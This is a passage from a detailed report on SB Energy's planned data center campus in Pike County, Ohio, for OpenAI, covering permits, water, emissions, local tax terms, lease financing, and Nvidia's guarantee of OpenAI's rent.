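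Sathe's promise may also leave some costs out. A very large new user can force a utility to strengthen lines and substations far from the site, and regulators have not settled who should pay for these upgrades. Consumer advocates from five states complained in July that a FERC order on large users in PJM did not address the question (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which considers oversight of local lines weak in general, filed a complaint with FERC three years ago. By its count, the state's utilities have since planned more than $4.3 billion of local transmission without adequate review (Howland, 2026, *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint*).

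Data centers can raise bills even without new lines. PJM buys generating capacity for the whole region at auction, so everyone pays more when demand grows faster than supply. On 5 August, PUCO (2026) ordered AEP Ohio to protect other customers from the effect of data centers on energy prices. Direct help for households has been small. Five data center companies have put $8.4 million into bill relief through AEP. In *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*, Shillcock (2026) calculated from the utility's figures that this is enough for about 21,000 people.

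SB Energy's gas plants are a better solution to this problem than most data center developers offer, provided they open on time. As long as the first 800 megawatts run without them, the campus will draw on capacity that other customers also need. The promise of lower prices is less believable. SB Energy could have plenty of spare power for the grid if plants open before the buildings they serve. But with 10.2 gigawatts of generation and 10 of load, a finished campus running at full power would have almost none left. It would also compete for gas with households that use it for heating and with the power stations that already supply more than half of Ohio's capacity, and the data center tariff does not cover the cost of that competition.

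## Permits, water, air pollution and the local response

Several agencies share the decision on whether SB Energy may build the PORTS-Pike campus. The Army Corps of Engineers rules on damage to streams and wetlands, the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) on water quality and air pollution, and the Ohio Power Siting Board on large power plants and transmission lines. The siting board approved gas plants for two other data centers on 19 November but had no authority over the data centers, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026).

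By early December, SB Energy had a construction stormwater permit, according to Ohio EPA records found by Salley. The permit, one of the smaller approvals, allows crews to move earth if they control the runoff. SB Energy still needed the approvals that were more likely to delay the campus.

### The main approvals

| Approval | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 | What a delay would hold up |
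|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to fill streams and wetlands, with an environmental review | Army Corps of Engineers | Application filed 27 May; decision expected by 29 January 2027 | Buildings on private land |
| Water quality certification and isolated wetland permit | Ohio EPA | Public comments closed 12 November; decision to follow | The Corps permit |
| Air permits | Ohio EPA | State filings describe a first gas plant of up to 1.77 gigawatts | Gas plants and backup generators |
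| Certificate for the first gas plant | Ohio Power Siting Board | Public hearing on 10 December | Construction due to start in early 2027 |
| Certificate for the 765-kilovolt line | Ohio Power Siting Board | Public hearing set for 27 October | Most buildings after the first 800 megawatts |
| Gas pipeline | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Proposed | Fuel for the gas plants |
| Release of federal land | Energy Department | Lease of part of the site announced in March | The few buildings on federal land |
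| Property tax exemption | Pike County and other local bodies | County commissioners approved non-binding terms on 18 November | The county's payments from SB Energy |

The Corps permit is the most likely to delay the buildings. A developer needs it to fill a federally protected stream or wetland, and the Corps cannot issue it until Ohio EPA certifies that the work will meet state water standards or waives its right to object. Federal law gives a state up to a year to decide. Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), a page on the federal government's permit tracker, lists two of the project's four federal reviews as complete. The Corps asked for more time on the other two and received it on 28 September.

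The Trump administration wanted to finish the environmental review in seven months, according to Latitude Media (2026). The January date would be about seven and a half months after the project joined the tracker. Latitude Media warns that a fast review could cause trouble later if a government less friendly to gas takes office. It also reports that the federal government, whose agencies are reviewing the project, will own the gas plants. *The Power Behind AI* (2026), a report by the Environmental Integrity Project, an American environmental group, argues that agencies should not rush reviews of data centers and their power plants.

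The federal review covers only part of the campus. In May, SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center* notice described several data center buildings and gas plants on 2,700 acres of private land. The tracker now describes two buildings on 1,300 acres and mentions no gas plants. The smaller area is consistent with Forster's (2026) report, in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, that the developer had halved the project area in its permit application.

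Pike County's November terms still allow for 17 buildings on several thousand acres, so the campus itself has probably not shrunk by half. SB Energy may have taken the land out of this application, planning to seek permits for it later. If so, the Corps could approve the first buildings without considering the effects of the whole campus.

Bats could also affect the schedule. SB Energy is consulting the US Fish and Wildlife Service about the northern long-eared bat, which roosts in trees in summer. Developers in Ohio usually have to clear such trees between October and March. A permit at the end of January would leave two months for that work, but if the decision came after March, some clearing might have to wait until autumn.

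### Streams and wetlands

The state water permits concern 14 streams and 18 wetlands in the lower Scioto River watershed, according to *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (Salley, 2026). Ohio EPA held a public meeting on the permits in Waverly, the county seat, on 4 November.

The application in that notice is for a Level 2 permit for isolated wetlands, which have no surface connection to federally protected waters. SB Energy's *Application for Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026), submitted on 28 May, listed a Level 1 permit, which Ohio reserves for fills of half an acre or less. The expected damage to isolated wetlands may have grown since May, although the two applications may not cover the same land. The May application put the whole 10-gigawatt complex on just 1,016 acres of private land.

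Forster (2026) reported on that application on 15 June in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, less than a week after The Information described a campus on federal land.

### Hearings on the gas plant and the transmission line

The siting board will hold a public hearing at Piketon High School on 10 December about the first gas plant, according to WKKJ's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026). Under Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4906.07 Public hearing on application* (2025), the board must hold a hearing 45 to 60 days after it receives a complete application, so SB Energy probably completed its application in mid or late October. If construction is to start in early 2027, the board will have little time to decide after the hearing.

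The board scheduled a hearing for Oct. 27 in Jackson, a town east of the campus, to take comments on AEP's 51-mile Baku-Gavin transmission line (Salley, 2026). A late decision on the line would mainly affect the buildings due after 2028.

### Contaminated land and groundwater

The Energy Department decides which parts of the old enrichment plant it can lease, and Ohio EPA oversees the cleanup. A delay at the plant would affect only a few of the data center buildings. WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) describes a county map with one smaller data center building inside Perimeter Road, which circles the old process buildings, and one other complex elsewhere on federal land.

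Pollution from the plant could still affect construction on private land. Workers at the plant used trichloroethylene (TCE), a degreasing solvent that causes cancer, and some of it reached the groundwater. Ohio EPA warned that pumping near the data center site could draw the solvent plumes beyond the federal boundary, according to *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’* (Salley, 2026). Pumping lowers the water table around a well, which makes nearby groundwater flow toward the well. Builders may need to pump water out of deep excavations even if they never drill a well for drinking or cooling water.

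Days after that warning, the Energy Department told the developer, SB Energy, that some federal air monitors and six groundwater wells now stood on the company's land and that the department needed permission to keep them there. SB Energy could solve this cheaply by guaranteeing access. Until it does, the government depends on the company's permission to keep some of the equipment that would detect contamination spreading during construction.

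In 2019 the local school district closed a middle school in Piketon after researchers found traces of enriched uranium inside it and a federal air monitor nearby had detected neptunium, another radioactive element. The Energy Department said the levels were too low to threaten health. Grading thousands of acres for the campus could raise dust from soil that has lain undisturbed for decades, so the risk depends on what is in the soil at each building site.

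### How the cooling system works

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Many large data centers remove this heat with cooling towers, which evaporate water and need a constant supply. At PORTS-Pike, SB Energy will instead circulate the same water through sealed pipes to carry heat from the building to the outside air. After filling the pipes once, the operator replaces only the water lost to leaks and maintenance.

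Avoiding evaporative cooling saves a large amount of water. Evaporative systems use about 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, by a common industry average. At that rate, 8 gigawatts of computers running at 80% of capacity would use about 70 million gallons a day.

The extra electricity needed for air cooling depends on the weather. Fans can provide most of the cooling on a cold day, but on a hot day the system also needs compressors, like those in a household air conditioner. At its peak the campus would draw about 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, while efficient data centers with evaporative cooling average about 1.1. If cooling accounted for the whole difference, using air would add 1.2 gigawatts to peak demand, but the real figure is probably lower because power equipment also loses some electricity.

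OpenAI says that, after the cooling system is first filled, the data center will use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people, including water for sinks, toilets, maintenance and landscaping. At a typical 15 gallons per office worker per day, 2,500 permanent workers would use about 40,000 gallons a day, before landscaping or equipment washing. The comparison is plausible for sealed, air-cooled buildings.

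OpenAI has not published an estimate of the campus's total water use and says it will do so once the site design is final. There appears to be no independent estimate either, so regulators may rule on some permits before residents know how much water the campus will use. OpenAI promises that the campus will use much less water than the enrichment plant did, but this is a weak test because that plant relied on cooling towers.

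The office comparison also leaves out the gas plants. Combined-cycle units have to condense steam, and those with cooling towers consume about 200 gallons of water per megawatt-hour. If SB Energy cooled the whole first plant that way and ran it at 80% of capacity, the plant would use almost 7 million gallons a day, well over 100 times the estimate for the office workers. Air-cooled condensers would avoid nearly all of that water use but make the plant somewhat less efficient.

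### Greenhouse gases

The gas plants could emit 53 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than all of New York City emits, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *74 Gas Power Plants Proposed for U.S. Data Centers*. The group ranks the Ohio project as the largest polluter of the 74. The group does not explain the calculation in its press release, but the figure is close to the most the plants could plausibly emit.

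A simple-cycle gas turbine emits roughly 0.55 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a combined-cycle plant emits about 0.37. If all 10.2 gigawatts were simple-cycle and ran continuously, they would emit about 49 million metric tons a year. The group's figure, converted from US tons, is 48 million.

A more realistic estimate uses the campus's likely consumption of 70 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that much electricity would emit about 26 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year with only combined-cycle plants, or 39 million with only simple-cycle turbines. SB Energy plans a mixture for the first plant, so emissions would probably fall between those figures, closer to the lower one if the company finishes the more efficient combined-cycle units quickly. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines would add roughly 3 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for every 1% of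 the gas that escapes.

The US electric power industry emitted about 1,485 million metric tons of carbon dioxide last year, according to Fortune (2026). By the estimate above, the campus would add 1.7% to 2.6% to that. A Bloomberg analysis, also carried by Fortune, found that 99 gas plants proposed for data centers would emit 318 million metric tons a year if they ran as much as gas plants normally do. The Environmental Integrity Project's total for 74 plants is nearly twice as high. The two lists differ, but assumptions about running time probably explain much of the gap. The Ohio plants may run more than gas plants normally do, since AI computers use power day and night.

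Federal rules could force deeper cuts. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2024 standards require new gas plants that run most of the time to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide from 2032. Capture equipment on this scale would be very expensive. But Latitude Media reported in August that electric cooperatives are pressing for repeal of the rules and that the Trump administration is unlikely to defend them.

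### Local air pollution

Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and damage the lungs, and fine particles, which can trigger heart and asthma attacks. The Environmental Integrity Project expects the 74 plants it studied, with a combined capacity of 143 gigawatts, to emit 44,281 tons of nitrogen oxides and 32,684 tons of fine particles a year. If the Ohio plants, with a capacity of 10.2 gigawatts, polluted at the same average rate per gigawatt, they would emit about 3,200 tons of nitrogen oxides and 2,300 tons of fine particles a year.

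This is only a rough guide, because the amounts depend on the turbines and pollution controls, but it suggests that the first plant alone would emit hundreds of tons of each pollutant. Federal law requires a developer of a plant with emissions that high to get an air permit before building starts and to install the best available controls.

Data centers usually keep diesel generators for power failures, and these need air permits too. They run for few hours but emit far more nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity than a modern gas plant. Their emissions at PORTS-Pike will depend on the number of engines and the hours that Ohio EPA allows.

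### Jobs and community funds

OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 and 2,500 permanent ones. Pike County has only about 27,000 residents, including children, so most of the construction workers will have to come from elsewhere. Federal projections are lower, at up to 30,000 construction jobs at the peak and more than 1,000 permanent ones, according to J News Network's *Leaders talk jobs, investment as PORTS campus takes shape in Pike County* (2026). The federal projections cover five years, so they may leave out the last buildings. All of these figures are forecasts, not commitments to hire.

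The $80 million in community funds is a firmer promise. SB Energy had already committed $40 million, and OpenAI agreed to match it under its commercial agreement with SB Energy and Nvidia, according to SB Energy. OpenAI's half is therefore a contractual promise between companies, which the county may have no right to enforce.

OpenAI's total of more than $160 million in benefits includes $84 million in credits for Codex, its programming tool, with $100 offered to each of about 844,000 students across Ohio. Few of them live in Pike County, and credits for its own software will cost OpenAI less than their face value. The company has also promised annual reports on local hiring, water use and energy use. It is still drafting a promised "Ohio Community Compact" with local groups, which will set out specific public commitments.

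### The tax exemption

OpenAI said in August that the project would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in state and local taxes. The county has since negotiated for much more. Under the terms in Pike County (2026), each data center building would be exempt from all real property tax for 15 years, and SB Energy would instead pay $1.5 billion to schools, the county and other local bodies.

Most of that sum depends on how many buildings go into operation. SB Energy would pay about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, or $1.38 billion over 15 years for all 17. It would pay the other $120 million by September 2029 whether or not any building was running. If the company stopped after nine buildings, the number that matches Nvidia's guarantee, local bodies would receive about $850 million.

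The exemption could still be generous to SB Energy. If the normal tax were 1.5% of a building's value each year, the annual tax on a $360 million building would be $5.4 million. A 472-megawatt data center building is probably worth more than that, even without the computers. Other payments may make up the difference, since WKKJ puts the whole package at $3 billion to $4 billion, including money for a new community foundation.

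The exemption would not apply to the gas plants, which could bring in substantial property tax. But states and counties generally cannot tax federal property, so the county could lose some or all of that revenue if the US government owns the plants, as Latitude Media reports.

### What residents and officials said

The terms are not yet binding. The county commissioners approved them on 18 November, hours after negotiators finished the document at 1:30 a.m. (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). They held a public meeting on the terms six days later. About 100 people filled the room, and after a 19-minute introduction by the county's lawyers, residents spoke about their land, health and homes. Salley (2026) reported in *Do our lives not matter?* that the county's team responded to them at the meeting.

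The county responded to the objections in writing, saying it wants economic development while protecting residents' quality of life. The terms include commitments from SB Energy on jobs, the environment, power use, roads, water and sewer lines, and emergency services. One supporter, quoted in SB Energy's announcement, wants local children to be able to stay in the county, find good jobs and buy homes. That argument carries weight in a county that lost a major employer when enrichment stopped, but it does not address the fears of people worried about their own homes or wells.

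Residents who oppose the campus itself have few places to object, because the state hearings cover only wetlands, pollution, power plants and power lines. The county has more leverage because SB Energy wants the tax exemption and the commissioners have not signed a final agreement. The commissioners also have a reason to sign soon, because the first $10 million is due within five business days of signing.

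## The lease and how SB Energy pays for construction

Under the non-binding terms that Pike County published in November, SB Energy would pay local bodies $100 million by September 2028, when it will have barely begun to collect rent on its first Ohio buildings. Construction will cost far more, and most of that spending also comes before the rent. SB Energy expects to spend about $176 billion on all its projects over roughly six years, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the company's prospectus as amended on 19 November. The company's revenue in the first nine months of this year was $177 million, about a thousandth of the planned spending.

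### What the leases require

OpenAI signed a separate lease for each of the 17 planned buildings. Ed Zitron, a well-known critic of AI spending, reports in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, a hostile reading of the prospectus, that SB Energy has placed the leases in 17 separate companies. Developers use such companies to borrow against one building and its rent. If one company defaults, its lenders normally have no claim on the others. SB Energy can therefore raise money building by building as permits and power arrive. But the split does little to spread the risk, because all 17 companies have the same tenant.

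OpenAI starts paying for a building only when it is complete and available. In August, OpenAI said development would depend on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. In early December, SB Energy still lacked several of the permits and most of the money. Satellite images taken between 27 October and 10 November show cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the amended prospectus.

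Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI has remedies, including terminating a lease, if SB Energy misses certain milestones, some of which concern water connections. SB Energy can also terminate a lease if the required credit support does not arrive on time. That right matters most for the second half of the campus, which Nvidia has not agreed to guarantee. If Nvidia declines and OpenAI cannot find another guarantor, SB Energy would have to choose between building without a guarantee and giving up its tenant. OpenAI's claim to the last 3.75 gigawatts is therefore less secure than a signed 20-year lease suggests.

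SB Energy bears most of the cost of delay. A late building earns no rent while interest accrues on its construction loan, and OpenAI may eventually be free to leave. If OpenAI stays, SB Energy should still collect the full 20 years of rent, but later, because each lease starts when its building is ready. A delay would also leave OpenAI without computing capacity it had planned to use.

As the owner, SB Energy also pays for cost overruns first, and it is unclear whether it could recover any of that money from OpenAI. Some landlords who build for a single tenant fix the rent in advance, while others set it as a percentage of the final construction cost, which passes much of any overrun on to the tenant.

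Some of the most likely causes of delay are outside SB Energy's control. In its prospectus, quoted by Latitude Media, the company says it does not expect to own or operate the gas plants, which a separate SoftBank affiliate is developing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the planned owner is a company held jointly by the US Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation. SB Energy says it has no binding or non-binding agreement with any government body on funding, building or running the plants.

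SoftBank also took a $3.7 billion charge in November to give up reservations for power equipment. Nine days later, SB Energy repeated in its amended prospectus that it had access to turbine reservations that fit its schedule. That could still be true if SoftBank had reserved more equipment than the Ohio project needs, but the charge is a reason to doubt the schedule. If SB Energy finished its later buildings before the plants could power them, it would probably collect no rent on those buildings.

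### The implied rent

SB Energy's backlog, the revenue it has under signed contracts but has not yet earned, gives a good estimate of the rent. The September prospectus put the backlog at $439 billion, including $430 billion from data centers, according to Latitude Media. Axios (2026) used the $430 billion figure. The other $9 billion probably comes mostly from contracts to sell solar power. The total was still $439 billion in November.

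Spread over 8.8 gigawatts and 20 years, the whole backlog comes to about $2.5 billion per gigawatt a year, or $20 billion a year for the Ohio campus. Leaving out the $9 billion gives a slightly better estimate:

- **Per gigawatt:** $430 billion divided by 8.827 gigawatts and 20 years is about $2.44 billion a year.
- **Ohio campus:** 8.024 gigawatts at that rate would cost OpenAI about $19.5 billion a year, or $390 billion over 20 years.
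- **Average Ohio building:** one of the 17 buildings would bring in about $1.15 billion a year.

This assumes that OpenAI and SoftBank pay the same rent per gigawatt in Texas as OpenAI will pay in Ohio. The assumption makes little difference, because Ohio accounts for 91% of the capacity.

The rent probably starts lower and rises. Zitron reports that SB Energy's schedule for the backlog is $1 billion in the first two years, $12 billion in the next two, $30 billion in the fifth and sixth, $39 billion in the seventh and eighth, and $357 billion after that. Zitron presents these as running totals, but they add up to $439 billion, so they must be amounts for separate periods. In the seventh and eighth years, from about mid-2032 to mid-2034, nearly every building should be open, and SB Energy would receive $19.5 billion a year from all its contracts, including about $17 billion from Ohio. The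 Ohio leases would then have about 16 years left on average, so the remaining $357 billion works out at roughly $22 billion a year. Annual rent increases would explain that rise, although buildings that open late could account for part of it.

OpenAI will probably pay for electricity on top of the rent, since Nvidia says its guarantee covers parts of both the lease and power payments. At an illustrative price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 70 terawatt-hours the campus is likely to use each year would cost $4.2 billion, and the chips are a further expense.

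SB Energy estimated the backlog itself, assuming that it completes the buildings and that OpenAI pays for the full term. About 97% of the money is due more than four years from now. SB Energy warns in the prospectus that it can give "no assurance" of finishing any project on time or at all.

### One main customer

OpenAI has leased 99.4% of SB Energy's data center capacity, including 753 megawatts of computing load in Milam County, Texas. SoftBank has the other 50 megawatts, at a Texas campus called Cosmos. Both of SB Energy's data center customers are also its shareholders.

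SB Energy says in its risk factors that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as both tenant and investor, according to Kotak Neo's *SB Energy Files For US IPO*. It also relies on outside financing partners to develop its campuses. Other risks in the prospectus include long waits for power equipment and growing opposition to data centers. The company had about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in operation in June, but it has never operated a data center or a gas plant.

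Because of the leases, an investor who buys SB Energy's shares is betting on OpenAI, and would do badly if another AI company took OpenAI's customers. That is hard to reconcile with what Samuel Kerr, head of equity capital markets at Mergermarket, told Reuters: that SB Energy would let investors benefit from the growth in AI without picking winners among the big cloud companies.

### What OpenAI received

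OpenAI holds warrants on SB Energy's shares, which SB Energy valued at $5.5 billion on 30 June. A warrant is a right to buy a share at a set price. The price here is one cent, according to SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*, an automated news summary, so the shares would be nearly free. The warrants cover about 4 million shares. OpenAI can use about 1.73 million of the warrants once the offering closes, and the rest as SB Energy's market value reaches set levels, TechRepublic reported in September.

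Several reports link SB Energy's warrants for OpenAI to the wrong lease. The Next Web's *SB Energy gave OpenAI $5.5bn in warrants to sign a 20-year lease* presents them as an incentive to sign in Ohio. According to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*, SB Energy granted them in January as part of a package that made OpenAI the anchor tenant in Milam County. The dates support w.media, since OpenAI signed the Ohio leases seven months later. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them.

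The warrants gave OpenAI a reason to sign in Ohio. A $390 billion set of leases makes SB Energy more valuable, which raises the price of OpenAI's shares in the company and brings the market-value targets closer. OpenAI also owns the SB Energy shares it bought for $500 million in January. SB Energy is seeking a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. At $50 billion, the warrants alone would be worth about a tenth of the company.

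SB Energy will treat the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent and deduct their cost from its lease revenue over the term. If the rental rate in Milam County is similar to Ohio's, OpenAI will pay about $37 billion over 20 years for the Milam County site, and warrants worth $3.6 billion would be a discount of about 10%. They would be less than 1% of the total Ohio rent.

Granting warrants saved SB Energy cash but will dilute its shareholders, meaning that each share will represent a smaller part of the company. The Next Web argues that the warrants cost SB Energy nothing today and that the investors who buy shares in the offering will bear the dilution. But SoftBank and the other existing shareholders will be diluted too, and new investors can offer a lower price because the prospectus discloses the warrants.

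OpenAI can also name a director to SB Energy's board for as long as it owns 5% of the shares, according to Zitron, who cites the Wall Street Journal. That could create a conflict of interest if the landlord and tenant disagreed over a missed deadline. SB Energy has also agreed to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028, far less than OpenAI has committed to SB Energy.

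### SB Energy's accounts

SB Energy reported a $3.21 billion loss for the first half of 2026, more than half of it from a $1.9 billion rise in the value of the OpenAI warrants. SB Energy records the warrants as a liability, so when its estimated share price rises, it must book a loss even though it has paid nothing. The reported loss therefore makes its business look worse than it was. Kotak Neo instead attributes the loss largely to investment in data centers.

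The loss for the first nine months was smaller, at $1.91 billion, which suggests some of the earlier paper losses reversed in the third quarter. The loss included $1.2 billion from revaluing warrants and $594 million of share-based pay. Without those and other specified non-cash items, SB Energy lost $117 million. If the $1.2 billion relates only to OpenAI's warrants, they were worth about $4.8 billion at the end of September, and the widely quoted figure of $5.5 billion is out of date.

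Revenue is a more serious weakness. It rose 66% in the first half, to $138.7 million. But subtracting that from the nine-month total leaves $38 million for the third quarter, less than half the $81 million of a year earlier. Almost all the revenue came from the power business. Data centers brought in $2.0 million over the nine months, and SB Energy expects its first data center rent late this year.

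At the end of September, SB Energy had $997 million in unrestricted cash and $1.16 billion in restricted cash. It owed $4.6 billion, including $1.2 billion due within a year. Management has concluded that the company can keep operating, but Cape Fear Advisors reports that this conclusion depends on a parent company's guarantee to complete a project due within twelve months. That project cannot be the Ohio campus, where no building will open before 2028.

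### Raising the construction money

SB Energy plans to spend $176 billion, including $173 billion on data centers. If every campus cost the same per gigawatt, Ohio's share would be about $157 billion, or $9.2 billion per building. Ohio's actual share is probably somewhat higher because SB Energy has already spent part of the money for its Texas buildings.

Most of this will have to be debt. In May, SB Energy sold its first high-yield notes, bonds that pay more interest because credit agencies rate them below investment grade. The money is for a 50-megawatt data center in Austin, Texas, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that advised on the sale. The tenant has a long triple-net lease, so it pays the property's taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent. The notes were SB Energy's largest project financing up to then, but the Ohio campus will have 160 times the capacity of the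 Austin data center.

If SB Energy borrowed 80% of $157 billion, or $126 billion, for the Ohio campus at 7% interest over 20 years, its loan payments would be about $12 billion a year. Rent of $17 billion to $19.5 billion would cover them and leave $5 billion to $7.5 billion for operating costs, taxes and profit. SB Energy could therefore repay the loans comfortably if it built the campus on budget and OpenAI paid its rent. Lenders have good reason to worry about both, which is why they want Nvidia to guarantee OpenAI's rent.

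At the same interest rate, the debt on an average building would cost about $43 million for each month that rent was delayed.

The example also leaves SB Energy needing $31 billion in equity, its own money, which absorbs losses before the lenders do. The company had raised a little over $1.8 billion from SoftBank, OpenAI and the investment firm Ares in the year to May, according to Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). Ares supplied $800 million of that as redeemable preferred equity, which behaves partly like debt because SB Energy can or must buy back the shares and they rank ahead of ordinary shares.

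The planned offering would raise $5 billion to $7 billion. With Nvidia's $3 billion investment, the total might be $8 billion to $10 billion, about a third of the $31 billion. But SB Energy does not need the full $31 billion at once. The first 800 megawatts would cost about $16 billion to build, which at the same ratio requires only $3 billion of equity. Once those buildings earn rent, SB Energy could borrow more against them and use the proceeds for later ones. It has not reserved the offering money for Ohio and could also spend it on its other projects, operating costs or acquisitions.

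SoftBank could put in more money, but it has heavy commitments. It took a $40 billion short-term loan in March to fund its investment in OpenAI and has been looking for longer-term financing to replace the loan, according to The Next Web. Lenders are also becoming more cautious. Oracle recently raised $16.3 billion for a data center, about as much as the first Ohio phase would cost. It needed the bond investor PIMCO to provide $10 billion after US banks pulled back.

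### Nvidia's investment: $1.5 billion or $3 billion

Nvidia has committed $3 billion and has paid $1.5 billion of it, which SB Energy (2026) announced in August. The payment was made under a prepaid forward contract, in which Nvidia pays immediately for shares it will receive later. It will get them at 90% of the offering price, so its $1.5 billion should buy shares worth about $1.67 billion.

Nvidia will buy the other $1.5 billion of shares at the full offering price, in a private sale alongside the public one. The purchase depends on the offering, and the agreement ends on 15 May 2027 if the sale has not closed. Zitron describes the second payment as the prepaid contract, but Cape Fear Advisors and Renaissance Capital treat the prepaid contract and the private sale as separate. The shares will have no voting rights, so Nvidia will have less formal influence over SB Energy than OpenAI has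 through its board seat.

The table covers the money SB Energy has raised or hopes to raise, including for projects outside Ohio.

| Source of money | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold to SoftBank and OpenAI | $1 billion | Announced in January |
| Ares' preferred equity | $800 million | Secured by January |
| Nvidia's prepaid contract | $1.5 billion | Paid; shares to follow with the offering |
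| Nvidia's private purchase | $1.5 billion | Waits on the offering; lapses 15 May 2027 |
| Public offering | $5 billion to $7 billion | No price or date set |
| Construction debt for Ohio | Roughly $126 billion in the example above | Mostly still to be raised |

### The delayed offering

SB Energy plans to list on the Nasdaq. Press reports say it aims to raise $5 billion to $7 billion. Its September filing covers up to $5 billion, according to Renaissance Capital (2026), though companies often change the amount before they sell shares. Early reports suggested a listing as soon as September, but in October The Information reported that the company was considering December or next year.

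The November amendment suggests that SB Energy still intends to list. The company added results through September, which kept its accounts recent enough under US rules to sell shares until about mid-February. After that, it will need audited results for all of 2026, which would probably push the sale into the spring, close to when Nvidia's commitment to buy the second $1.5 billion of shares expires.

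## What Nvidia guarantees and when it would have to pay

Nvidia has promised to cover losses of up to $105 billion if OpenAI stops paying for the first nine Ohio buildings. The limit came down from about $250 billion during the negotiations. This guarantee will matter far more to SB Energy's lenders than the $1.5 billion Nvidia invested in the company in August. The terms are in a filing of 17 August and in the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed nine days later, with a template of the contract attached.

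The contract is a residual value guarantee, under which the landlord first tries to recover money from the property by finding another tenant or selling it. If that brings in less than an agreed figure, called the guaranteed minimum value, the guarantor pays the difference. Under an ordinary rent guarantee, the guarantor instead pays the rent each month in the tenant's place.

### One guarantee for each building

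The August filing describes "multiple residual value guaranties", according to Universal Asset Owners (2026). Nvidia provides one for each of the nine buildings, and the template names a separate landlord company for each building. The landlord agreed to sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided the guarantee, so OpenAI could not have rented these buildings on the same terms with its own credit. OpenAI's parent company separately guarantees everything the tenant company owes.

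Each guarantee takes effect when the lease on its building begins. Nvidia expects the first lease to begin in its fiscal year 2029, which starts at the end of January 2028, and the ninth in 2030. Until the first lease begins, Nvidia has almost nothing at risk in Ohio except its shares in SB Energy. If the $105 billion were divided equally among the buildings, Nvidia's exposure would be about $23 billion once two leases had begun.

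The building must also meet the readiness conditions in the lease before Nvidia owes anything for a shortfall. If OpenAI failed after a lease had begun but before the building was ready, SB Energy could still finish the work to the agreed standard and then make a claim. If finishing no longer made commercial sense, Nvidia and SB Energy could agree to abandon the building, and its guarantee would end. The contract also defines a termination payment for a building that is not ready, but Nvidia redacted the amount and any clause showing who would owe it, so Nvidia may carry a little of the construction risk.

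### From a missed payment to a claim

The guarantee can be triggered only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay certain costs under the lease by the end of the grace period. In either case, the landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so. A late payment that the landlord forgives would not trigger the guarantee, nor would a breach of another duty, such as maintenance.

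The landlord doesn't have to send OpenAI a termination notice first. This probably matters most in a bankruptcy, because US law generally stops a landlord from ending a lease just because the tenant has gone bankrupt.

SB Energy must promptly tell Nvidia about any default, and Nvidia may then pay OpenAI's bill, though it doesn't have to. One month's rent on an average building would be roughly $96 million, so covering a brief cash shortage would cost Nvidia much less than a claim for billions.

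If nobody pays, the landlord sends Nvidia a formal notice. Nvidia has a set period to check that the default is real and decide what to do, and the landlord cannot end the lease until Nvidia has decided. Before asking Nvidia to help with the building's bills during this period, the landlord must use up OpenAI's security deposit and any payments from a reserve set aside for its loans. It must also pursue OpenAI's parent company and claim on OpenAI's insurance for lost rent. Any money it collects from the parent company or the insurance reduces what Nvidia could owe.

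### Nvidia's choices after a default

The contract gives Nvidia five options for each building.

| Nvidia's choice | What happens to the building | What Nvidia would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant | Rent and other lease costs, but no shortfall payment |
| Re-let | The landlord looks for a new tenant | Any shortfall against the minimum value |
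| Sell | The landlord puts the building on the market | Any shortfall against the minimum value |
| Let the lease end | The landlord gets the building back | Detailed terms redacted |
| Wait | Nvidia delays its decision for up to a year | Certain costs during the delay, then the cost of whichever other option it picks |

Taking over the lease makes sense if Nvidia has a user for the building. Nvidia could name a cloud company that wanted more capacity, which would keep its chips in use without a large payment to SB Energy. Without such a user, taking over the lease would be expensive, since rent for an average building comes to about $23 billion over 20 years.

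In a temporary slump, Nvidia would have reason to wait, because it could spend up to a year looking for a tenant instead of forcing a sale while prices were low. But it would have to make that decision separately for every building OpenAI had stopped paying for, possibly nine at once.

### How much Nvidia would pay

Nvidia redacted the exact formula, but a Reuters story carried by Euronext confirms that it would pay only the shortfall.

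Take an invented example, a single data center with a guaranteed minimum value of $12 billion:

| Recovered by re-letting or selling | Nvidia pays | Landlord receives in total |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | Nothing | $12 billion |
| $8 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Nothing | $12 billion | $12 billion |

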